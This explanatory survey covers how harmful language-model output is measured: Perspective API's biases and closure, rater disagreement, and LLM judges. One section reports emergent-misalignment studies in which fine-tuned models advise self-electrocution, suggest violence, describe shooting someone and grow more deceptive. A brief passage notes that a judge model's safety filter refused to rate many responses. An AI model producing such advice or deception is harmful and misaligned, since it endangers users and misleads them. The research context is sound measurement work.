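Recording why people find each statement unacceptable would show what share of the unacceptable statements are toxic, which I2D2's estimate leaves open. Suppose people call 60 of the 500 flagged statements toxic, and 1 of the 2,500 others. The toxic rate would then be about 0.2%, with an interval of roughly 0.14% to 0.38%, and only about a fifth of the unacceptable statements would be toxic.

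Labelling each of 3,000 statements three times would take 9,000 judgements. At 15 seconds per judgement, that is 37.5 hours of work. It would cost about $560, before platform fees, at the $15 an hour that Bhagavatula and colleagues paid their crowdworkers. They used about 1,500 hours of GPU time to generate the 16 million statements.

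## How toxicity scores compare with human readers

Most published toxicity rates for small models are based on how many texts Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more. Several studies have tested whether people would also call those texts toxic.

### Checks on web pages and on generated text

For their 2020 study, Gehman and colleagues had three members of their team judge the toxicity of 100 web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2. These judgments matched Perspective's toxicity ratings for 88% of the documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation was 0.83 for the documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. With only 100 texts of each kind, chance could explain the gap in agreement, but probably not the gap in correlation.

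Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a language model's output is a different kind of text. They also found a flaw in the usual test, which stops each continuation after 20 tokens and can cut "assistant" to "ass", triggering the classifier. When they let their own model write up to 100 tokens and trimmed the text to whole sentences, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.44 to 0.37 for non-toxic prompts, even though longer texts have more room for insults. Part of GPT-2's figure of 0.48 may be due to this flaw.

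### After detoxification, most high scores are false alarms

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and made it less toxic in three ways. The first was to train it only on documents that Perspective scored below a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the data. The second was an output filter, which generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated clearly harmless. If none qualified, it kept the least toxic one. The third was PPLM, which shifts the model's internal state as it generates text.

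For each version, the researchers selected 300 continuations, oversampling those with high Perspective scores. At least three people rated each continuation on whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. The toxic rate in the table is the chance that Perspective scores at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. The last column is the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings.

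| Version | Toxic rate, toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Output filter, training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| All three methods (training data filtered at 0.05) | 0.08 | 0.49 |

People found the detoxified models less toxic on average. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer to be toxic than would be expected from the scores, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest treatments, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives, including a description of a beer (0.90) and an advert for double bass lessons (0.95).

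The correlation fell in some cases, but PPLM alone raised it, and the model combining all three methods left it unchanged. That last result is weak evidence about high scores, because only three of that model's continuations reached the top quarter of the scale.

False alarms take over partly because of how Jigsaw scaled the scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose that nine in ten texts with a score of 0.9 are toxic in such a dataset. If *s* is the score and *p* is the share of toxic texts in some other collection, then

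odds that the text is toxic = s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p)

If 2% of the texts in a collection are toxic, there are 49 harmless texts for every toxic one. The odds that a text scoring 0.9 is toxic are then 9 to 49, so only 16% of texts with that score are toxic. If 0.2% of the collection is toxic, that share drops to 1.8%. The formula assumes that toxic and harmless texts each resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, so it may not fit generated text exactly. Still, reading the score as a probability of toxicity, as Gehman and colleagues do, can be badly wrong for a model that rarely writes toxic text.

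### Texts that score too high or too low

Many of the false alarms mention a minority group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations from Welbl and colleagues' unmodified model and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of continuations that scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

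Perspective also gives higher scores to African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. It scored 27.9% of AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with white Americans. The tweets' subject matter could explain part of this gap. To test Perspective on generated text, Welbl and colleagues had the strictly filtered model continue tweets in both dialects. Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 22% of the AAE tweets and 14% of the others. Human raters saw no clear difference (average ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), though a sample of 100 texts per dialect could miss a small one.

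Hostile text without rude words tends to score too low. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. All five services missed too much implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged too many replies that argued against hate. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 survey cites a test on tweets from the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 score for detecting incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

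Changing the toxicity threshold can't reduce both errors at once. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer harmless texts about gay people but misses more polite hostility. Filtering text with a similar classifier makes this problem worse, because the hostile text that gets through is mostly polite.

The errors also vary by language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A model that appears more toxic in German than in Hindi may therefore be equally toxic in both.

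### What detoxification does to minority dialects

If a classifier mistakes a dialect for toxicity, a model trained to avoid high scores may learn to avoid the dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this on GPT-2 medium with four detoxification methods: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, choosing the least toxic of ten outputs, and GeDi, which combines the generator's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on toxicity data.

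One study measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on pairs of non-toxic tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English (AAE) and one in white-aligned English. Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on the AAE tweets. With GeDi, a detoxification method, the ratio rose to almost 400 as the method's strength increased. PPLM, another detoxification method, doubled perplexity on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English but quadrupled it on tweets that mentioned a minority.

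Xu and colleagues also had the detoxified models continue 50 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 50 in white-aligned English, and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with unmodified GPT-2's. The detoxified models did worse on the AAE tweets than on the white-aligned ones in fluency, style and staying on topic. The difference was largest for staying on topic, where crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text to GPT-2's only half as often for AAE as for white-aligned English.

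All four detoxification methods used human-labelled comments for training. In such data, African American English (AAE) and mentions of minorities are more often labelled toxic, both because crowdworkers misjudge an unfamiliar dialect and because many truly toxic comments attack minorities. The detoxified models also became worse at predicting harmless tweets in white-aligned English, probably in part because they had been trained on comments instead of tweets. That difference doesn't easily explain why their predictions worsened more for AAE.

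Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern when they filtered training data. Their unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the models trained on filtered data were worse at predicting the sentences about female actors.

They also showed that an output filter can do this kind of damage without raising perplexity much. Suppose a filter accepts any text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives every text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of *n* tokens, this means that

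increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε)/n

where the loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If a filter lets through only one in 100 million texts about women, the loss on a 100-token text about a woman rises by at most 0.18. A small rise in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a filter spares text about minorities, and developers should also count how often it rejects harmless text about each group.

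### Disagreement among readers

People often disagree about toxicity, so the human standard depends on who labels the text. Agreement among Welbl and colleagues' raters was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The instructions left several kinds of text open to interpretation, including sarcasm, neutral reports about war, quotations of toxic remarks and rudeness towards Nazis. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, were a particular problem because a language model belongs to no group.

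Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ratings). More conservative people also found these posts less offensive (−0.37), but rated African American English as more toxic. Raters' race made a smaller difference. On a five-point scale, Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85, and white participants gave them 3.59.

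A second study with 571 posts showed similar but weaker effects of beliefs. Perspective's scores for anti-Black text were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs, so its agreement with human readers depends on who the readers are.

The people a text is about may also judge it differently from everyone else. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims and women, with three ratings from members of the group and three from other people. The posts are useful for judging language models because a model wrote them for an earlier dataset, ToxiGen. GPT-4o added surrounding comments to some.

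The group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. When they disagreed, outsiders usually saw harm where group members saw none, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that group members saw. Perspective matched the group members' labels 58.6% of the time. About 40% of the posts in the dataset were toxic, so if the test posts had the same mix, labeling every post harmless would have been about as accurate.

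These results don't mean that demographic groups have uniform opinions. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language with a statistical model that accounts for how strict each person generally is and how offensive each text is. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect on its own.

Some effects appeared only for certain texts or combinations of traits. In one dataset, the number of hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another, ratings fell with age among conservatives but rose with age among liberals. When the researchers split the raters of a third dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

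*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised toxicity labels to raters' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets, even though its method deliberately shrinks small effects towards zero and so can miss real ones. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes towards reclaimed slurs also differ within communities, so recruiting a few members of each group isn't enough to represent its views. Publishing each rater's labels lets readers check for such differences.

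### What majority vote hides

Most datasets keep only the label that the majority of raters chose. Suppose one reader in five finds a text demeaning. If three random people label it, the chance that at least two object is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. The dataset will therefore usually record the text as harmless, just like a text that offends nobody.

The rule for combining raters' votes can change the measured toxicity rate by a large factor. For example, three raters might each label the same 1,000 generated texts. If all three call 10 texts toxic, only two call another 15 toxic, and only one calls another 45 toxic, the toxicity rate is 1% when the vote must be unanimous, 2.5% by majority and 7% when one vote is enough.

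Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured this loss in HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive, which wouldn't affect a count of toxic posts. The other disputed posts, about 29% of the whole test set, had at least one "normal" label, so whether they count as toxic depends on the voting rule.

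The raters also marked the words that led to their decision. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the marked words overlapped substantially, so careless reading doesn't seem to explain the disputes between "hateful" and "offensive".

A classifier trained on the majority labels was 69% accurate overall, but 80% accurate on posts where all raters agreed and 58% on disputed ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because when two raters outvote a third, a randomly chosen one of the three matches the majority only 67% of the time. More worryingly, the classifier's confidence averaged 71% when it was wrong about a post that raters had called hateful or offensive.

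Two other training methods didn't close the gap. Training on the proportions of each label made almost no difference. Modelling each rater separately and averaging the predictions lowered the model's confidence in these errors to 50%, but also lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed before training, for example by having raters use a graded scale of harm, though they haven't tested this.

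### Scores that changed without notice

Perspective's scores also depend on when the text is scored. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, as mentioned in the first section, and reported the results in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). (The paper's counts of toxic prompts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%, not 49%.) The dataset originally had 25,000 full sentences in the top quarter of the scale, and only 5,228 of them still scored that high.

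The changes affected comparisons between models too. HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time, kept each model's scores from the day it was tested. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of its 37 models, the share of text rated toxic changed for 13 of them. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0% for the same text, and the model moved from 35th to 23rd place.

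Such shifts can make a new detoxification method look better than it is. For a method called UDDIA, the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. An equally effective method whose outputs were scored later would have appeared to reduce toxicity by a further 29%.

If researchers rescore the continuations but keep the prompts' old labels, the "toxic" group includes many prompts that no longer count as toxic. Models then seem less toxic than they would if the researchers had rescored the prompts too. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring everything at the same time and publishing the date with the outputs.

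Hartmann and colleagues also report an undocumented limit in Perspective, which scored only the first 501 characters of a text. This wouldn't affect a 20-token continuation, but an insult at the end of a long chatbot reply wouldn't change the score. If the limit already applied in 2020, the estimate that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents are toxic is based only on the first 501 characters of each document.

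### After Perspective closes

Researchers can follow Pozzobon and colleagues' advice only until 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw ends the service. In its closure notice, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with switching to another.

After Perspective's closure, nobody will be able to check or update a published score, so GPT-2's figures from 2020 will remain tied to a version of the classifier that outsiders can't examine. Researchers also won't be able to score a new model's output with Perspective to compare it with those figures.

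Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some basis for comparison. The release includes record identifiers instead of the texts, so users have to find the originals themselves. Someone who builds a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective, which could help convert old rates roughly into new ones. The archive can't be used to recover scores from earlier versions of Perspective or to score new model output.

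For new studies, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a fixed version and calibrated scores. Fixing the version makes a rate repeatable, but the classifier still makes the same errors. Researchers can correct for those errors with human labels for a random sample of the output, as in the previous section, which makes the rate less dependent on a particular classifier.

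No existing replacement for Perspective meets all ten requirements set by Hartmann and colleagues. Detoxify is open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it can change without notice. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harmful text, so two studies using the same classifier may measure different things.

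A successor should have numbered versions, an exact definition of what it measures, and separate published results for each language. It should take into account who is speaking to whom. Its score should reflect how many people would find a text toxic, to preserve the minority opinions that a majority vote discards. It should be independent of the models it evaluates, and several institutions should fund it so that no single one can shut it down.

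Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the old models and labelling guidelines, and call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group. Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, is a precedent. Hartmann and colleagues haven't estimated what a successor would cost, and they name long-term funding as one of the main obstacles.

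## General-purpose language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also label text if its prompt describes what to look for. Researchers can ask it about cruelty, dishonesty or bad advice as easily as about insults, which makes it attractive for counting morally unacceptable output. But the estimated rate depends on how they word the criteria, where they set the cut-off and which model they use.

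### From written criteria to a rate

Most studies that use such a judge follow roughly the same steps:

1. The researcher writes the criteria and puts them into a prompt, together with the text and the question it answers, if there is one.
2. The judge returns a label or a score, often from 0 to 100.
3. Software counts the text as unacceptable if the score is below a cut-off.
4. A second prompt asks for a coherence score, and the researcher sets incoherent texts aside. Gibberish can get a low score in step 2 without being harmful.

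Consider two invented rubrics. Rubric A reads "Score this text from 0 (it encourages harm) to 100 (nobody would object)". Rubric B adds "False or insulting text should also score low". A judge might give these scores to the four example sentences from the first section:

| Text | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a barking dog without water | 5 | 5 |
| Left-handed people are bad parents | 25 | 10 |
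| Only an idiot pours the milk first | 60 | 30 |
| Bicycles have three wheels | 95 | 25 |

Suppose a collection of 1,000 texts contains five of each kind, and the other 980 score high. With rubric A, the rate is 0.5% if the cut-off is "below 20" and 1.0% if it is "below 30". With rubric B, it is 1.5% for "below 30" and 2.0% for "30 or below". The highest rate is four times the lowest for the same texts.

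There are also two ways to read the score. The simple way is to take the number that the judge writes. The other is to use the probabilities that the judge model assigns to every possible number:

score = Σ t × p(t) / Σ p(t), summed over the numbers *t* that the judge could write

If the judge gives "30" a probability of 60% and "20" a probability of 40%, the weighted score is 26. With a cut-off of "below 30", the text counts as unacceptable by its weighted score but not by the judge's most likely answer, which is 30.

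### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Researchers have often used language models as judges to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

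In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Their training data included ordinary questions answered with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The financial and sports sets each had 6,000 examples.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-14B. They asked the trained model eight harmless questions, 50 times each at a temperature of 1, and had GPT-4o mini score the answers. Following Turner and colleagues, they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. With only eight questions, the result depends heavily on which ones they chose.

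Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that, after training on the bad sports advice, small Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models had rates of misaligned answers below 10%. To test whether any unusual training would have a similar effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one about unpopular tastes in art and music and one with answers that mention excrement. On the same eight questions and with the same cut-offs, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. A rate of a few percent in a small model is therefore weak evidence that the bad advice itself changed the model's behaviour.

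Domingues and colleagues compared models before and after training. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 prompts about eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out prompts on the subject of the training data. If *r* is the rate before training and *r′* the rate after it, they report

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 5% to 24% is a shift of 0.2. The table gives averages over the datasets.

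| Model | Parameters | All eight behaviours | Abusive or toxic text | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 | 0.162 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 | 0.178 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 | 0.173 | 0.587 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.334 |
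| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 | 0.311 | 0.446 |

Model size had no clear effect here. Training on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no shift, so the content of the bad answers must have mattered. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because the model also did 6.7 percentage points worse on ordinary tests. The researchers suspect that Qwen3.8 barely changed because their training method applies to less of its unusual architecture.

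*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) did find an effect of size. After training on insecure code, only two of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters. For small models, the training data seem to matter more than the exact size. Insecure code had little effect on them, but bad advice often made them misaligned.

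### What a toxicity classifier would miss

In an invented example, a model trained on risky financial advice writes a friendly reply advising a retired couple to put all their savings into one cryptocurrency. Most readers would object to the advice, but a toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score because it contains nothing rude, hateful or threatening.

Some misaligned answers are also toxic. Schreiber and Goldstein asked a model trained on insecure code to complete a sentence about being betrayed, and it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. A toxicity classifier should flag this answer.

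Domingues and colleagues' separate scores for deception and abusive text show that one can rise much more than the other. Deception was already common before training, at 46% to 70%, so Gemma 4's shift of 0.425 is a rise of at least about 13 percentage points. Its rate of abusive text rose by less than 5 points. Even that rise may overstate how often the model would produce abuse unasked, because many of the abuse prompts ask for insults or hateful remarks. Researchers could measure the share of misaligned answers that a toxicity classifier misses by running one on the answers that the judge flagged.

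Tests made of harmful requests can also miss misalignment. Rao and colleagues ran one such test, StrongREJECT, on a model that gave harmful answers to harmless questions, and saw no strong sign of misalignment.

A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which behaviours changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

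### Different rates from the same answers

Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways to measure how much the judging procedure matters. The last two columns show the misalignment rate without and with counting scores exactly at the cut-off.

| Training data | Judge | Borderline scores don't count | Borderline scores count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad legal advice | GPT-4o mini | 26.9% | 42.0% |
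| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |
| Answers about excrement | GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Answers about excrement | GPT-5 mini | 5.2% | 7.2% |

The difference between "below 30" and "30 or below" is so large because the judges often give a score of exactly 30. Weighted scores rarely equal the cut-off, and using them gave a rate of 32.7% for legal advice under either rule. Replacing GPT-4o mini with its successor raised one of the rates from 3.7% to 8.0% for the same answers.

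The misalignment rate also depends on whether incoherent answers are counted. The model trained on unpopular tastes gave 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent, and 54 of the coherent answers were misaligned. That is 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. In Domingues and colleagues' study, training lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that were coherent by 27 percentage points, so the two rates could differ a lot for such a model.

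The choice of cut-off affects comparisons between models less than it affects the rates themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether a second round of training reduced misalignment. It did in at least 96% of 75 runs at every cut-off used between 20 and 40, but the average reduction grew from 1.6 percentage points at a cut-off of 20 to 6.7 at 40.

The choice of questions can matter more than the judge. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked their eight main questions after seeing which ones led to interesting behaviour. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

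Studies that copy the same judge may word its instructions differently. The prompt that Gupta and colleagues print begins by warning that the model might be harmful and ends by asking the judge not to miss any harmful cases. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead prints a short, neutral prompt, which it attributes to Turner and colleagues. The warning may push borderline scores down, so researchers comparing results should check the wording.

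*UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge human rights violations, shows how much a prompt can affect their judgments. One judge, Fanar, an Arabic-centred model from Qatar, missed 14 violations for every false alarm with one prompt and 20 with another. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered this to five. Examples changed how readily the judges flagged a response, but didn't make all of them more accurate.

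Length is another possible source of error. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model, and that it stayed aligned even after further training on bad advice. But the good examples were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths were similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They attribute the difference to the training data, but the judge may have contributed, because language-model judges tend to favour long answers. Having people label answers of different lengths would help separate the two explanations.

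### Judges compared with human readers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, checked Claude Opus 4.8 against people who didn't know which experimental condition each answer came from. The answers came from large models, and the researchers had induced misalignment with examples in the prompt instead of further training. Their statistics for 320 answers correspond to these counts:

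| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned according to people | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| Acceptable according to people | 3 | 270 | 273 |
| Total | 43 | 277 | 320 |

The judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98.9%. In the condition with the most misaligned answers, people rated 31.3% of answers as misaligned and the judge rated 27.5%, so the judge undercounted. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge's rates are conservative.

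That conclusion wouldn't carry over to a collection with little bad text. If 1% of the texts were unacceptable and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 1.9%, nearly twice the true rate. By the formula for flag rates given earlier, this judge undercounts when the true rate is above about 7% and overcounts when it is lower. The 7% figure is uncertain because it depends on only three false alarms.

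Domingues and colleagues compared nine judges with one person's labels for 425 responses, many chosen because they were hard to judge. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.74, and GPT-4o scored 0.63. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and GPT-4o came out slightly ahead (0.62 against 0.59) when the researchers weighted the responses to match the full set, so neither model is clearly the better judge on this evidence.

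The main results used Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini together as judges. On abusive text, the two models agreed closely with each other (above 0.88) but much less with the human labeller (0.51 and 0.59). The comparison is rough because the human labels covered only about 22 responses per behaviour and favoured difficult cases. Still, it fits the earlier evidence that two judges can agree and both be wrong.

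A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 completions three times on a scale from 0 to 10, and it gave 94% of them the same score every time. But its scores differed from GPT-4.1 mini's by 2.3 points on average. GPT-4.1 mini gave 81% of the completions a 0 or a 10, while Haiku did so for only 39%, so the same cut-off would mean different things for the two judges.

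Researchers also worry that a judge will be lenient towards models from its own family. Domingues and colleagues checked for this by leaving out responses from the family that dominated their labelled sample. Agreement with the human labels fell by 0.10 for Llama 3.1 70B, by 0.04 for GPT-4.1 mini and by almost 0.3 for two judges that they didn't select. They found no clear evidence that favouring its own family had inflated the Llama judge's agreement. Agreement can also fall because some responses are harder to judge, so a more direct test would count how many bad answers each judge misses from its own family and from others.

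### Small models as toxicity judges

Judging can take little compute if a small model does it well. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (January 2026), Zhang and colleagues asked small models to label statements from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities. AUC normally measures how well a model ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Harmless text flagged | Toxic text missed | AUC |
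|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 53.2% | 0% | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.1% | 0% | 0.995 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 46.4% | 0.7% | 0.764 |
| Phi-3.5 mini, instruction-tuned | 19.5% | 0% | 0.902 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.929 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.961 |

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than half of the harmless statements, and the instruction-tuned version flagged almost none. They are the only pair in the comparison that differs only in tuning. Tuning doesn't guarantee a good judge, since the older Llama 2 chat model was nearly as bad as the base model. Because ToxiGen's harmless statements also mention minorities, the first column shows how strongly each model overreacts to such mentions.

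The AUC column adds no information to the two error-rate columns. Each AUC equals 1 minus the average of the two error rates, as it does when answers are yes-or-no and not ranked.

Llama 3.1 8B's near-perfect AUC of 0.995 needs some caution, because ToxiGen has been public since 2022 and newer models may have seen it in training. The AUC also measures agreement with ToxiGen's own labels rather than with readers in general. As the previous section described, members of the targeted groups often disagree with outsiders about ToxiGen's posts.

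Even a false-alarm rate of 1.1% is high for a collection like I2D2's, where Delphi flagged only 1.3% of the statements. Everyday statements about bicycles would probably cause fewer false alarms than statements about minorities, but someone would have to measure this.

A model can recognise toxic text well and still write it. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B was the best judge in this comparison, but it had the highest rate of toxic output of the four models in the same researchers' stress test.

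### Agreement on moral questions

GPT-4 was 79.5% accurate when Delphi's developers tested it on their own data. Newer models do better on similar questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) took 500 items from ETHICS, one of the datasets behind Delphi, and had three people relabel each one. The table shows how often each model matched the majority label. The "everyday acts" items ask whether an act is morally wrong, and the "fairness" items ask whether an expectation or treatment is reasonable.

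| Model | All items | Everyday acts | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 91% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 94% | 88% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3% | 93% | 85% |
| Gemma 27B | 85.9% | 92% | 73% |
| Gemma 12B | 78.5% | 91% | 81% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's because the items and labels differ. All three closed models now have successors, so the figures are probably a lower limit for the best current models.

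Gemma 12B, which is slightly too large to count as a small model, did almost as well as the closed models on everyday acts. Its overall score is low mainly because its answers matched people's on only 50.5% of the items that ask which of two outcomes is better, about what guessing would achieve. Researchers could consider using it to count unacceptable acts, but they shouldn't trust it with every kind of moral question.

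Two people labelling the same item agreed 88.1% of the time, which is close to the closed models' scores. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models' scores measure agreement with the majority label, which is easier to match than one person's label. With three people and two possible labels, 88.1% agreement between pairs means that about 18% of the items had a split vote. One person disagrees with the majority on each split item, so the average person matched the majority on about 94% of all items. This figure somewhat favours the people, since their own votes helped to form the majority, but it means that the models haven't clearly reached human level on this test.

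The three closed models agreed with each other 91.2% of the time, more often than the people did. A researcher who gets the same answer from all three may conclude that an item is clear-cut when people are divided over it.

The models' reasons also differed from people's. For everyday acts judged to be wrong, annotators could choose from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and respect. The overlap between two people's choices averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.69 between two closed models. This difference matters if a researcher wants the judge to sort unacceptable texts into cruel, dishonest and disrespectful ones, but not if the researcher only wants to count them.

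All of these items were in English, and the labels came from a pool of five people, too few to represent even one country. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral ratings with surveys of moral views around the world. The models understated the differences between countries and rated most topics as more acceptable than people did. Larger and multilingual models were no better. The study included models as old as GPT-2 Large, so it is weak evidence about the best current ones. But if a judge has this bias, it will undercount text that people in more conservative countries would reject.

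Judges can also err in opposite directions on the same material. In *UDHRBench*, ChatGPT falsely flagged human-rights violations more often than it missed real ones, while Grok, Gemini and Fanar did the reverse. Switching between these judges could therefore raise or lower the estimated rate even if they were equally accurate. Fanar's built-in safety filter also refused to judge many responses, most often the bad ones. If researchers drop the refused cases, the estimated rate falls because the worst text isn't counted.

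### A fixed open judge or a stronger closed one

Suppose a developer measures a model's output every month, and 2% of it is always unacceptable. The judge catches 80% of the bad texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones, so it flags 2.1% in total. Then the judge's provider updates it, and it starts to flag 1.5% of the good texts. The flag rate rises by almost half, to 3.1%, although the true rate is still 2%.

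A closed model may change while its name stays the same, which is why Liu and colleagues recorded the date and raw output of every run. An open model avoids this problem because the developer can keep the same file and settings for years.

Newer closed models also make weighted scores harder to compute because they restrict access to token probabilities. Domingues and colleagues found that OpenAI's original GPT-5 models don't return these probabilities, later GPT-5 versions return at most five per token instead of 20, and GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them. The researchers had to exclude all of these models as judges, regardless of how good their judgement might be.

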